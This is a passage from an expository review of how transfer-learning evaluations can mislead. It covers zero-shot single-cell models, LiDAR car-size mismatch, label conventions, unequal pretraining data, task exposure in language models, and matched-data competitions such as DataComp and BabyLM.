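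They also analysed training on both datasets at once, with a weight of α on the target error and 1 − α on the source error. The weighted error then differs from the target error by at most

(1 − α) × (½ × divergence + λ).

As α approaches 1, both the divergence and λ stop mattering. Fine-tuning has a similar effect, although it uses the datasets one after the other instead of together. This effect is the formal counterpart of the repair in the hospital example. In an illustration with values close to those of the review experiments, the best weight for the source data fell to zero once there were about 3,130 labelled target examples. Beyond that point, even unlimited source data would not help, and a good score would reflect only the target's labels.

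### Single-cell models without fine-tuning

Biologists have found a case in which fine-tuning concealed a weakness. Single-cell sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell of a tissue sample. Geneformer and scGPT are networks that were each pretrained on around 30 million human cells, mainly by predicting hidden parts of the gene data. Both performed well in their original papers when fine-tuned. But a biologist with a new sample often doesn't know which cell types it contains, so has no labels for fine-tuning.

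Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, froze both networks and used them to turn each cell into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They then measured how well the embeddings grouped cells of the same type in five datasets. Overall, both networks did worse than the simplest alternative, which was to use the activity of the 2,000 genes that varied most, and worse than two established methods, Harmony and scVI. scGPT beat all three alternatives on only one dataset, a collection of blood cells.

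Geneformer's embeddings also retained differences between laboratories. In a pancreas dataset assembled from five sources, they grouped cells mainly by experiment instead of by cell type. On every dataset, the experimental batch explained more of the variation in the embeddings than in the original measurements. A model fine-tuned with labels can learn to ignore such source-specific cues.

The pretraining itself seems to be part of the problem. When Kedzierska and colleagues tested scGPT on its own pretraining task, its basic predictions of gene activity were worse than predicting the average. Pretraining did help with clustering, where the pretrained versions of scGPT had higher median scores than a randomly initialised copy. But a version pretrained on 33 million cells from many tissues did slightly worse than one pretrained on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells.

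The comparison has some weaknesses. Harmony and scVI trained on each target dataset and knew which batch each cell came from, but did not use the cell types. Two of the five datasets were in scGPT's pretraining data, and part of another was in Geneformer's, though this overlap can't easily explain poor scores. Unlike in ordinary direct transfer, no model assigned cell types. For part of the score, Kedzierska and colleagues grouped the cells at 20 levels of detail and kept the level that best matched the true types, so target labels influenced every method's result.

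A developer of Geneformer had given a more favourable account in an interview in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, saying that the model improved accuracy both zero-shot and after fine-tuning on limited data. The zero-shot example was the discovery of a gene regulator in heart muscle cells, which laboratory experiments then confirmed. Finding a regulator is a different task from grouping cells by type, so both accounts can be right.

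A larger study has since supported the main finding. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, tested 13 single-cell models. Their zero-shot clustering test used 13 datasets, including six published too recently for any of the models to have trained on them. The baseline selected the 2,000 most variable genes and compressed them to 50 numbers per cell with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method much older than these networks. It ranked second overall, behind the model SCimilarity.

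After fine-tuning to name cell types, most of the models and the baseline reached about 98% accuracy, so F alone showed almost no difference between them. Pretraining helped when labels were very scarce. With one labelled cell per type, raw gene activity gave an average accuracy of 54%, and most of the pretrained models did better. With five per type, raw gene activity reached 88%, and only five of the 13 models consistently beat it.

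Hou and colleagues also argue that evaluation choices caused some of the poor results that others have reported for these models. Their evidence comes from a different task, predicting the effect of altering two genes at once. After they corrected the methods, several models matched a simple baseline that adds the effects of altering each gene alone, instead of falling far behind it. None had a lower prediction error than the baseline, and the correction does not affect the clustering results.

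Another benchmark, *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis*, ranked scGPT, Geneformer and CellFM highest among 11 models. The ranking combines performance with ease of use, so it doesn't contradict the zero-shot results.

### Car sizes in Germany and the United States

A very low D can also suggest that a model learned less than it did. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied detectors that draw a three-dimensional box around each car using LiDAR, a laser scanner that records its surroundings as a cloud of points. Of the five datasets in the study, KITTI was recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo in American cities, and nuScenes in Boston and Singapore.

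The scores below are average precision for cars within 30 metres and in clear view. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box exceeds 0.7, where overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover.

A detector trained on KITTI scored 11.9 on Waymo, compared with 85.3 for one trained on Waymo, a transfer gap of 73.4 points. (The paper's text presents the 11.9 as a result for its "Moderate" cases, but both figures come from the "Easy" rows of its table. The Moderate scores are 12.3 and 67.9.)

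To find out why, Wang and colleagues lowered the required overlap and tested on KITTI. Below about 0.4, detectors trained on the other datasets did roughly as well as those trained on KITTI, so they had been finding the cars but placing inaccurate boxes around them.

Size was the main reason. The average car box is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high in KITTI, and 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79 in Waymo. A predicted box of average KITTI size placed inside one of average Waymo size would have an overlap of only 0.53, and the car would count as missed. A scanner measures a car from one side, so the detector has to infer the rest from the cars it trained on.

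The next table shows what happened when Wang and colleagues corrected the sizes in different ways.

| Source → target | Direct transfer (D) | Size difference added to predictions | Further training on resized source cars | Fine-tuned on ten target scenes | Trained on target (S) | True sizes substituted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI → Waymo | 11.9 | 16.2 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 | 77.1 |
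| KITTI → Argoverse | 27.7 | 9.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| KITTI → nuScenes | 13.3 | 10.4 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 | 33.5 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 13.1 | 3.9 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Argoverse → KITTI | 33.9 | 5.7 | 46.1 | 49.7 | 82.5 | 59.2 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 13.4 | 31.5 | 35.6 | 58.7 | 82.5 | 63.9 |

The results in the last column are useful only for diagnosis, because the method requires ground-truth labels. Wang and colleagues kept the position and angle of each detected box but gave it the true dimensions. This raised the KITTI-to-Waymo score by 65.2 points, closing 89% of the transfer gap. It closed only about half the gap from Argoverse to KITTI, so differences other than object size matter more there.

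The practical correction needs only the average length, width and height of cars in each dataset. Wang and colleagues resized every car in the source scenes by the difference in averages, adjusted the laser points inside it to match, and trained the detector further on the altered scenes. From KITTI to Waymo, this raised the score from 11.9 to 53.3. This 41.4-point gain is the paper's headline result and the largest in the table. Between US datasets, the gains were smaller, and some scores fell.

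Adding the same difference directly to the predicted boxes was much less reliable and lowered the score in four of the six rows. The detectors had already adjusted partway towards the new sizes, so adding the full difference often overshot them.

The corrected scores are not strictly direct-transfer scores, because Wang and colleagues calculated the target averages from the target dataset's labelled boxes. These averages are only three numbers, however, and Wang and colleagues could get similar ones from car sales figures for Germany and the United States. Correcting with the sales figures gave slightly worse results, but they were still much better than with no correction.

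Fine-tuning on a few labelled scenes helped even more in most cases. With ten Waymo scenes, the KITTI detector's score rose from 11.9 to 70.9. In the other direction, detectors pretrained on Lyft or Waymo and fine-tuned on 20 KITTI scenes did about as well as one trained from scratch on 500. A reader who saw only the direct-transfer score of 11.9 might have thought that the original detector could barely find American cars, but would not have learned from the fine-tuned score alone that it misjudged their size.

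It matters whether the cars themselves differed in size or people only drew the boxes differently. Wang and colleagues found that most boxes fitted the laser points tightly, and concluded that the cars themselves were larger. Sales figures mostly support this. American cars were 0.75 metres longer than German ones in the sales figures and 0.78 metres longer in the datasets. But the difference in width was 0.14 metres in the sales figures and 0.37 metres in the datasets, so looser boxes may account for part of the width difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that more local and older sales data would bring the figures closer.

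On this evidence, the detector's failure was mostly real, though narrow. A self-driving car that places the end of a pickup truck almost a metre short of its true position has a serious problem, even if the error is easy to correct.

### When datasets disagree about labels

The driving datasets also have conflicting labelling conventions. Waymo labels all kinds of vehicles as cars, so a detector trained on it tends to report trucks as cars, which lowers its score on other datasets. Argoverse counts Ford F-Series pickups as cars, while nuScenes labels some of them as trucks. As with the vans, a detector can't satisfy both rules for the same vehicle.

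Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues tried to measure how much of the performance loss in direct transfer comes from mismatched category names and how much from changes in appearance (*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, 2026). They trained the same kind of detector on each of four photograph datasets and tested each trained detector on all four. COCO and Objects365 contain everyday scenes, and Cityscapes and BDD100K contain street scenes for driving research.

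Each test was scored twice. The stricter scoring considered only the categories that the two datasets share. The more lenient scoring replaced each predicted category name with the most similar name in the target dataset, as measured by CLIP, if the two were close enough. It left the boxes unchanged. If mismatched names were the main problem, the lenient scores should have been much higher.

Lenient scoring raised the results for all 12 pairs of different datasets, but only by 0.012 to 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with lenient scoring, results across datasets ranged from 0.030 to 0.322, while detectors tested on their own datasets scored between 0.198 and 0.402. The paper's tables and text are inconsistent about which dataset was the source in each pair, so its claims about the direction of transfer are unreliable, but this does not affect the size of the gains.

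Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that changes in appearance and context dominate in the hardest cases. The small gains from converting label names show that near-synonyms are not the main problem, but they probably understate the effect of label conventions. The stricter scoring had already excluded categories that appear in only one dataset, which removed much of the mismatch. Converting names also can't correct for annotators who draw looser boxes, ignore small objects or label a crowd as one item. It would not have helped the KITTI detector, which already labelled the cars correctly but got their size wrong.

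### What a low score means

The most direct way to separate the model's errors from differences in labelling conventions is to have someone relabel a few hundred target examples under the source's rules, then measure the agreement with the target's own labels. If the agreement is 90% and the model scores 62%, conventions can explain about 10 points of the shortfall and the model's errors account for most of the rest. If the agreement is 65%, a score of 62% is weak evidence against the model. None of the studies in this section measured this agreement.

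Human scorers disagree even when they follow the same rules, which sets a similar limit. In sleep staging, two human scorers agree about 83% of the time, so a model that agrees with a new clinic's labels 80% of the time is already close to the level of a second human scorer.

Even without relabelling, the pattern of errors gives some indication of the cause. Mismatched labelling conventions usually produce a consistent error, such as counting every van as a car or drawing every box too tight by a similar margin. Poor generalisation is the more likely cause when the model misses objects altogether, or when its accuracy drops sharply at night or with a different scanner while a model trained on the target dataset remains accurate.

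If fine-tuning on a few labelled examples fixes a detector, that does not show why direct transfer failed. Ten labelled scenes can teach a detector that American cars are longer, which is a fact about the world, or that vans count as cars, which is a rule of one dataset. Both would produce a low D and a large adaptation gain. But a detector that only used a different rule for vans would still have put its boxes in the right places on an American road, whereas the KITTI detector's boxes would have been too short.

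## How unequal pretraining data distorts comparisons across papers

Retraining a competing model takes time and money, so many papers copy its score from the paper that introduced it. The rows of the resulting table then differ in both method and pretraining data. If one row is 4 points above another, the gap may come from a better method or from better pretraining data.

Suppose one paper reports method A after pretraining on collection P_A, and another reports method B after pretraining on collection P_B. Let D(B, P_A) be the direct-transfer score that B would have reached with A's data. Then

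D(B, P_B) − D(A, P_A) = [D(B, P_A) − D(A, P_A)] + [D(B, P_B) − D(B, P_A)]

The first bracket compares the two methods on the same data, and the second is what B gained from having different data. A table of copied scores contains only the left-hand side of the equation. The same equation holds for fine-tuned scores.

Training from scratch uses no source data, so its scores avoid this problem, but only if every weight started out random. Some robot models that *EBench* listed as "from scratch" did not meet this condition. Even one frozen, pretrained component, such as a text encoder, reintroduces the problem.

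### Amount, closeness and task exposure

Pretraining data can be unequal in amount, in closeness to the target, and in how much they train the model on the test task, even when they don't overlap with the test set. For example, the target dataset might consist of night-time photographs from woodland cameras, in which the model has to name the animal. Two models differ in amount if one has pretrained on a million web photographs and the other on ten million. They differ in closeness if one has pretrained on a million web photographs and the other on a million night-time woodland photographs. They differ in task exposure if both have pretrained on the same million woodland photographs, but one was trained to fill in hidden patches and the other to name the animals.

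All three inequalities fully affect direct-transfer results, because the model gets no target labels to make up for what its pretraining lacked. They affect fine-tuning results less, because fine-tuning trains every model on the target's images and task. A model that lacked these in pretraining can catch up if there are enough labels, as the COCO detectors did.

That protection isn't reliable, though. In the EEG label experiment, the benefit of pretraining grew with the number of target labels. Ye and colleagues' model scored lower on RoboTwin after extra pretraining on data from other robots, even when it was fine-tuned on all of RoboTwin's training data.

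### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, method A is pretrained on 1 million images and scores 70 on direct transfer, while method B is pretrained on 10 million and scores 74. If ten times as much pretraining data raises the score by 5 points, B would have scored 69 with A's 1 million images, one point below A. B's 4-point lead therefore combines a 5-point gain from the extra data with a 1-point loss from the method.

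The figure of 5 is the weak point because researchers rarely know how much B itself would lose with a tenth of its data. They use an estimate from another model instead and assume that all methods gain equally from more data. The table shows what happens if that assumption is wrong, with the reported scores fixed at 70 and 74 in every row.

| Gain from tenfold data | A with 1 million | B with 1 million | A with 10 million | B with 10 million | Better method |
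| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 for both | 70 | 69 | 75 | 74 | A |
| 2 for both | 70 | 72 | 72 | 74 | B |
| 2 for A, 5 for B | 70 | 69 | 72 | 74 | A with little data, B with much |

In the last row, neither method is better in general. This could easily happen if A were a small network that had already learned most of what it could from a million images. It could also happen near the top of a scale, where a method that scores 97 can't gain 5 points.

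### Optical flow: the same networks with newer training

Optical flow means estimating how every pixel moves between two frames of a video. In 2020 a network called RAFT beat earlier designs by a wide margin, including PWC-Net from 2018, and researchers mostly credited its architecture. But RAFT had also been trained with newer methods. Sun, Rubinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Architecture and Training for Optical Flow*, retrained both networks with the same modern techniques and the same newer pretraining dataset, then fine-tuned them. Error on KITTI, a driving dataset, is the percentage of pixels with a badly wrong estimate. Error on Sintel, which comes from an animated film, is the average in pixels on the version without effects such as blur.

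| | PWC-Net | RAFT | RAFT's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI, as published | 7.72% | 5.10% | 2.62 points |
| KITTI, retrained | 5.54% | 4.31% | 1.23 points |
| Sintel, as published | 3.45 | 1.94 | 1.51 pixels |
| Sintel, retrained | 2.31 | 1.55 | 0.76 pixels |

About half of RAFT's published advantage disappeared on each dataset, and Sun and colleagues attribute the rest to the architecture alone. Their interpretation is reasonable, although the two networks still trained for different numbers of steps. The half that disappeared reflects differences in training techniques as well as data.

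The retrained PWC-Net also overtook several newer designs on KITTI. Its error fell from 7.72% to 5.54%, while VCN, Flow1D and MaskFlowNet had published errors between 6.11% and 6.30%. These results don't show that the 2018 design is the best of the four, because the other three were not retrained and the comparison now favours PWC-Net.

The same paper provides a test of the equal-gain assumption. Sun and colleagues replaced one synthetic pretraining dataset, FlyingChairs, with a later one, AutoFlow, for RAFT and for IRR-PWC, a close relative of PWC-Net. They kept the rest of each network's training recipe the same. The errors are for direct transfer, before any fine-tuning.

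| | KITTI, FlyingChairs | KITTI, AutoFlow | Sintel, FlyingChairs | Sintel, AutoFlow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRR-PWC | 44.06% | 26.95% | 4.30 | 3.01 |
| RAFT | 32.52% | 19.92% | 2.64 | 2.57 |

On KITTI, the AutoFlow data lowered IRR-PWC's error by 17.1 points and RAFT's by 12.6, which was 39% of the original error for each. On Sintel, the gains were unequal both in points and as a proportion, with error falling 30% for IRR-PWC and 3% for RAFT. Using the proportional gain measured on one network to correct the other's score would therefore have worked well on KITTI but badly on Sintel.

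### What more source data is worth

To measure how the amount of pretraining data affects results, researchers have to keep the method fixed and vary only the amount of data. In EEG-Arena, a benchmark of brain-signal models, Chen and colleagues pretrained one network, REVE-base, six times on between 600 and 30,000 hours of recordings, with the same architecture, training objective and optimisation algorithm. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on the most data scored 6.69 points higher than the one pretrained on the least on people whose recordings it had also trained on, and 4.22 points higher on new people.

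That is the effect of 50 times as much data. If each tenfold increase added the same number of points, ten times as much data would add about 3.9 points for familiar people and 2.5 for new ones. The 5 points in the invented example are therefore a little high for this field, but of the right order of magnitude. More hours of data may also have meant more training steps, in which case some of the gain comes from the extra computation. Chen and colleagues chose REVE-base because it ranked first among the pretrained models on one of the benchmark's two kinds of input, so a weaker design might gain less.

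Such an experiment was needed because the released models in the benchmark differed in architecture, training strategy, and the amount and quality of their pretraining data. Chen and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its score, and REVE-base even did better than the larger REVE-large. Size could still matter, because its benefit could be hidden if some of the large models had poor data.

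The best recent evidence on direct transfer comes from functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In *Many Brains, One Geometry*, Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues (2026) trained a network, BRAID-fMRI, to identify which picture a person is looking at. The network turns a brain scan into a list of numbers in the same form that CLIP produces for images, then ranks candidate pictures by how well they match. The score is the percentage of scans for which the right picture is in the top ten.

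The study used eight datasets. For each target, it left out the whole dataset, including all its participants and pictures, and trained on the others, adding one source dataset at a time. The table compares accuracy with the final set of sources to accuracy with the initial set.

| Target dataset | Relative gain in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| NSD | 92.1% |
| BMD | 69.0% |
| BOLD5000 | 60.9% |
| NOD | 32.0% |
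| THINGS | 25.3% |
| Deeprecon | 11.7% |
| GOD | 10.9% |

These gains are percentages of the starting accuracy, not percentage points. A gain of 92.1% could be a rise from 2% to 3.8% or from 20% to 38%, so the figures can't be compared with the EEG ones. They do show that the same network design can look almost twice as good on the same target because its developers had more source data.

Why the extra data helped is less clear. Each new dataset added scans, but also new people, pictures and scanners, and Khajehnejad and colleagues say that their experiment can't separate the amount of data from its diversity. Amount alone is an unlikely explanation, because some added datasets did not help and the largest gain was for NSD. NSD supplies about half of all the scans in the collection, so the network had the fewest scans to learn from when NSD was the target.

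The paper's main comparison has this problem. On the same eight people, BRAID-fMRI averaged 35.0%, compared with 27.1% for a decoder in the style of an earlier system called MindEye and 21.1% for a simple linear method. The two baselines were trained separately for each person, while BRAID-fMRI was trained on all eight datasets. Its 7.9-point lead over the MindEye-style decoder therefore combines the benefits of its design and of pooling data. The ability to learn from pooled data is a strength of the design, but we can't tell how well BRAID-fMRI would do with only one person's scans.

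### Closeness with the amount held equal

Two language models can be pretrained on the same amount of text and still be very unequally prepared for a test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured this by choosing pretraining documents for their similarity to a benchmark. The researchers used a neural network to turn web documents and the benchmark's training questions into lists of numbers, then scored a sample of the documents by their closeness to the nearest question. They trained a simple classifier to predict that score for the rest of the collection and kept the highest-scoring 10% of the text.

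In one experiment, every model had 7 billion weights and was trained on 140 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so only the choice of documents differed. MMLU contains exam questions with four options, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions. HellaSwag tests common sense, and Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Documents chosen to resemble | MMLU | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | Lambada |
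| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 50.8 | 59.2 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 67.0 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 15.6 | 61.5 | 68.2 |
| Lambada | 26.2 | 25.5 | 53.1 | 75.5 |
| All ten benchmarks in the study | 48.9 | 40.4 | 59.9 | 74.0 |

On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the same architecture trained on the same amount of text scored from 26.2% to 53.0%. A reader who saw those two scores in different papers would probably assume one model was much larger or much better designed.

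Pretraining on text that resembles the benchmarks can raise scores nearly as much as pretraining on ten times more text. Without any selection, the average over the ten benchmarks was 56.0% after 140 billion tokens and 63.3% after 1.4 trillion. With documents chosen to resemble the benchmarks, it was 62.3% after 140 billion tokens. Strong existing ways of filtering web text needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much computation as this method to reach the same accuracy.

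Test overlap explains hardly any of this. The researchers used the benchmarks' training questions to choose documents and removed text that overlapped with the test questions. Leaving that text in changed the average by only 0.2 points. Task exposure is harder to rule out, because the documents most similar to exam questions may be quizzes or worked exercises. But even the highest-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark questions, so most can't have been close imitations.

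The choice of benchmarks can also reverse a ranking. With 1.4 trillion tokens, data matched to the ten benchmarks averaged 66.5% on them, compared with 65.0% for data matched to 39 other benchmarks and 64.8% for data from DCLM-Baseline, a general quality filter. On the 39 others, the data matched to the ten came last with 44.2%, behind the data matched to the 39 (46.4%) and DCLM-Baseline (46.3%). The effect of closeness also varied between tasks. With a second collection of web text, matched data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests language understanding. No single correction for closeness would therefore work across a whole table of results.

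### An "unseen" domain that resembles ImageNet

Domain generalisation is a branch of computer vision that tests how well a model works on a new style of image. The OfficeHome dataset, for example, contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, or domains: art, clip art, product pictures and real photographs. Researchers train on three and test on the fourth. This training includes no images from the fourth domain, but nearly all the networks start from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

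In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the scores came from the three training domains or from ImageNet. They trained one pretrained network on the training domains in two ways, as a linear probe and by full fine-tuning. Neither version trained on the test domain, so both scores are D. The table combines OfficeHome with PACS, which has seven kinds of object in different styles. Distance is a standard measure of how much two image collections differ, here the test domain and ImageNet.

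| Test domain | Distance from ImageNet | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OfficeHome, real photographs | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| OfficeHome, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

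In the three domains closest to ImageNet, the network did better when its features were kept fixed during training on the training domains. In the domains further away, it did better when training could change its features, by 31.2 points for sketches. Yu and colleagues conclude that many scores in this field mostly measure how well a method preserves what the network learned from ImageNet.

The feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described could also put the probe ahead of fine-tuning, even if the pretraining data contained nothing like the test images. The probe's lead alone is therefore weak evidence that the pretraining data contained similar images. The pattern across distances is stronger evidence, though it comes from seven domains in two datasets that also differ in their number of classes.

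Yu and colleagues also repeated the OfficeHome test with a network pretrained on ImageNet's photographs without their labels. Full fine-tuning averaged 57.3%, down from 65.5%. Both networks were pretrained on the same photographs, so most of this 8.2-point loss probably reflects task exposure, because the first network had already learned to name objects. The linear probe fell much further, from 67.9% to 43.4%, and no longer beat fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that less information about the test domain had leaked in during pretraining. But features learned without labels often need fine-tuning before a simple classifier can use them. With another label-free method, the probe scored 7.5% and the fine-tuned network 53.8%.

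Here, unlike in the other cases, the rival methods usually had the same pretraining. The comparison could still mislead, because a method that did little more than preserve the ImageNet features would rank highly on photographs, and readers would credit it with learning from the training domains. When Yu and colleagues retested ten methods with starting weights that were either pretrained without labels or random, the ranking changed.

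### Task exposure in 56 language models

The most thorough study of task exposure is *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025). They noticed that from late 2023, developers began to report pretraining practices that prepare models for benchmark tasks. Some developers mixed written instructions and their answers into the pretraining text. Others rewrote some of the text as questions and answers, or chose their mixture of sources by checking which one gave the best benchmark scores. These practices give newer models more training on the kinds of task being tested, though they aren't cheating.

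They collected 56 base models, language models not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. The models date from 2021 to June 2024 and have between 70 million and 70 billion weights. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematical word problems. Each prompt contained five worked examples, but the models were not trained on the tests, so the scores are close to D. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Hugging Face had replaced both benchmarks on its popular public leaderboard by the middle of 2024.

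Newer models usually train with more computation, so a plain comparison with older ones would be unfair. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated each model's computation, C, as 6 times its number of weights times its number of training tokens. For Llama 2 70B, that is 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. For Llama 3 8B, which is far smaller but read 15 trillion tokens, it is 7.2 × 10²³. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

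accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new + error

Here r is the accuracy from guessing, and c is the point below which extra computation doesn't improve accuracy. Above c, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of C, with slope α. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones at equal computation.

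The newer models' lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, both statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical problems with solutions for GSM8K. The older models, some of which had started at chance level, improved far more than the newer ones. After fine-tuning, neither lead was distinguishable from zero, and the estimate for MMLU was −0.5 points.

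The newer models had a higher D and a similar F, so their adaptation gain was smaller. A small adaptation gain can mean that a model generalises well, but here it probably meant that the models had already been trained on the task.

The fine-tuning also changed the ranking of individual models. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, they moved by an average of 4.8 places and a maximum of 16. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 models clearly beat the Llama 2 models at equal computation, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend.

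Fine-tuning hid a real advantage for the single-cell models, but it is unlikely to have done so here. Although the difference between old and new models disappeared, the fine-tuned models' scores still varied widely and rose with computation as before, so the tests could still distinguish strong models from weak ones.

In another experiment, which did not depend on fine-tuning, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed how the questions were presented. In ARC and HellaSwag, the tester usually doesn't show the model the possible answers, but checks which one it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this form. When the same answers were listed as options A to D, a lead about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. When the lettered options were removed from MMLU, the newer models' lead there disappeared. Newer models were therefore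 better at answering multiple-choice questions, but did not necessarily have more knowledge. Test questions in the training data can't easily explain this, because a model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both forms.

The effect can also be produced on purpose by fine-tuning only the older models on task data. This gave them a lead over their original versions similar to the one newer models had. The lead disappeared when both groups were fine-tuned further.

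Whether such a lead is unfair depends on what the comparison is for. Someone who needs a model to answer multiple-choice questions should pick the one that answers them best, however it learned. But the original scores would have badly misled someone who wanted to know whether developers had found better architectures or better ways to use computation.

The evidence is weaker for GSM8K than for MMLU. In a second version of the regression, the remaining lead was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). These results are compatible with a real difference of up to about 6 points on GSM8K in either direction.

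The correction worked less completely on the five benchmarks that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested from Hugging Face's newer leaderboard. Newer models led on all five. Fine-tuning removed the lead almost entirely on two of them, GPQA and MuSR, and cut it by 40% on a third, BBH, where it was no longer significant. But it cut the lead by only 19% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 33% on the hardest problems of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and both leads remained significant. Newer models may have been genuinely better at these, or the fine-tuning data may have been too different from the tests. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers deleted six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

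## Ways to make comparisons fair

When competing methods had different pretraining data, researchers can retrain them all on the same data, adjust the scores statistically, or give every model the same extra training before the test. Only retraining makes the data equal, but few groups can afford to retrain large models.

### Fixing the data

In a matched-data comparison, every method trains on the same data, so any difference in score beyond random variation comes from the methods. Competitions make this practical because the organisers set the rules about data and each team trains only its own entry.

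A closed track allows only data that the organisers supply, while an open track lets teams bring their own. DataComp, a competition for image-and-text models like CLIP, has both. According to LAION's *Announcing DataComp*, teams in the closed track choose examples from pools of between 12.8 million and 12.8 billion images with text, and teams in the open track may use any data that do not overlap with the 38 test tasks. Everyone then trains with the same procedure, so DataComp compares ways of choosing data rather than ways of training. At the medium scale, training runs through 128 million examples, so if a team keeps only 16 million, its model trains on each one eight times on average. *DataComp-LM* (2024) set up a similar contest for language models, with one training recipe at each scale.

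Even in a closed track, a team can choose training data to suit the test. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) reports 40.1% accuracy on ImageNet at DataComp's medium scale, using a filter that learned from ImageNet's labelled training images which examples to keep. The final model did not train on those images, but their labels influenced which examples it trained on. ImageNet was therefore not an unseen target, although the paper calls the score zero-shot.

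A fixed pool can also change over time. DataComp's organisers stored links to the images instead of the images, and some links no longer work or now lead to something else. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used only the part of the pool that was still available. A strict comparison with earlier entries would require rerunning them on that same part.

BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, limits the amount of text but lets teams use the official corpus or build their own. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. A corpus may contain up to 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. During training, a Strict model may process at most 1 billion words, including repeats, and a Strict-Small model 100 million, which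 usually means ten passes through the corpus. The organisers introduced this second limit after the 2024 competition, where entries that used more computation tended to score higher. They decided against limiting computation itself, partly because it is harder to measure than words.

The rules also allow a second model to help with training, for example by generating training text or grading the entry's output. Teams must choose this helper from an approved list but may train it on any amount of text. All the text it generates counts towards the entry's word limit. The entry may learn from the helper's output probabilities only if the helper's own training text also counts towards that limit.

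These rules equalise the amount of text, but not how closely it resembles the test or how much it exposes a model to the test tasks. A helper model trained on trillions of words could write 100 million that closely resemble those tasks. So far this strategy doesn't seem to have won, since no entry in the former track for interactive training beat the models in the Strict track. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on a Strict-Small entry, documents the role of its helper models separately because readers cannot tell it from the word count alone.

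Chinese BabyLM, a Chinese version of the competition, has stricter rules on task exposure. Its *Participation Guidelines* (2026) ban the evaluation datasets' fine-tuning, validation and test splits from the pretraining corpus. The organisers also rerun the winners' training and test the models on tasks kept hidden until after submission.

Optimization-AI's *MaxCLIP Competition* reverses DataComp's design by fixing the data and leaving the training method open. Its three datasets contain 1 million, 10 million and 100 million images, and every model processes 1 billion examples. Each image in the smallest dataset therefore appears about 1,000 times.

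| Competition | What the organisers fix | What teams choose | What a higher score can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DataComp, closed track | Pool of examples, architecture, training procedure | Which examples to use and how often | Better selection from the same pool |
| DataComp, open track | Architecture, training procedure | Any data without test overlap | Better data, including better access to data |
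| BabyLM, Strict | Number of words | Text, architecture, training method | A better overall approach for that amount of text |
| MaxCLIP | Data, architecture, number of examples processed | Training method | A better training method for those data |

A weakness of all these designs is that the ranking of methods may change with more data. The best method with 10 million words could be worse than others with 10 billion, so a matched-data result applies only to the scale the organisers tested.

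### Labelling the data, or leaving out a competitor

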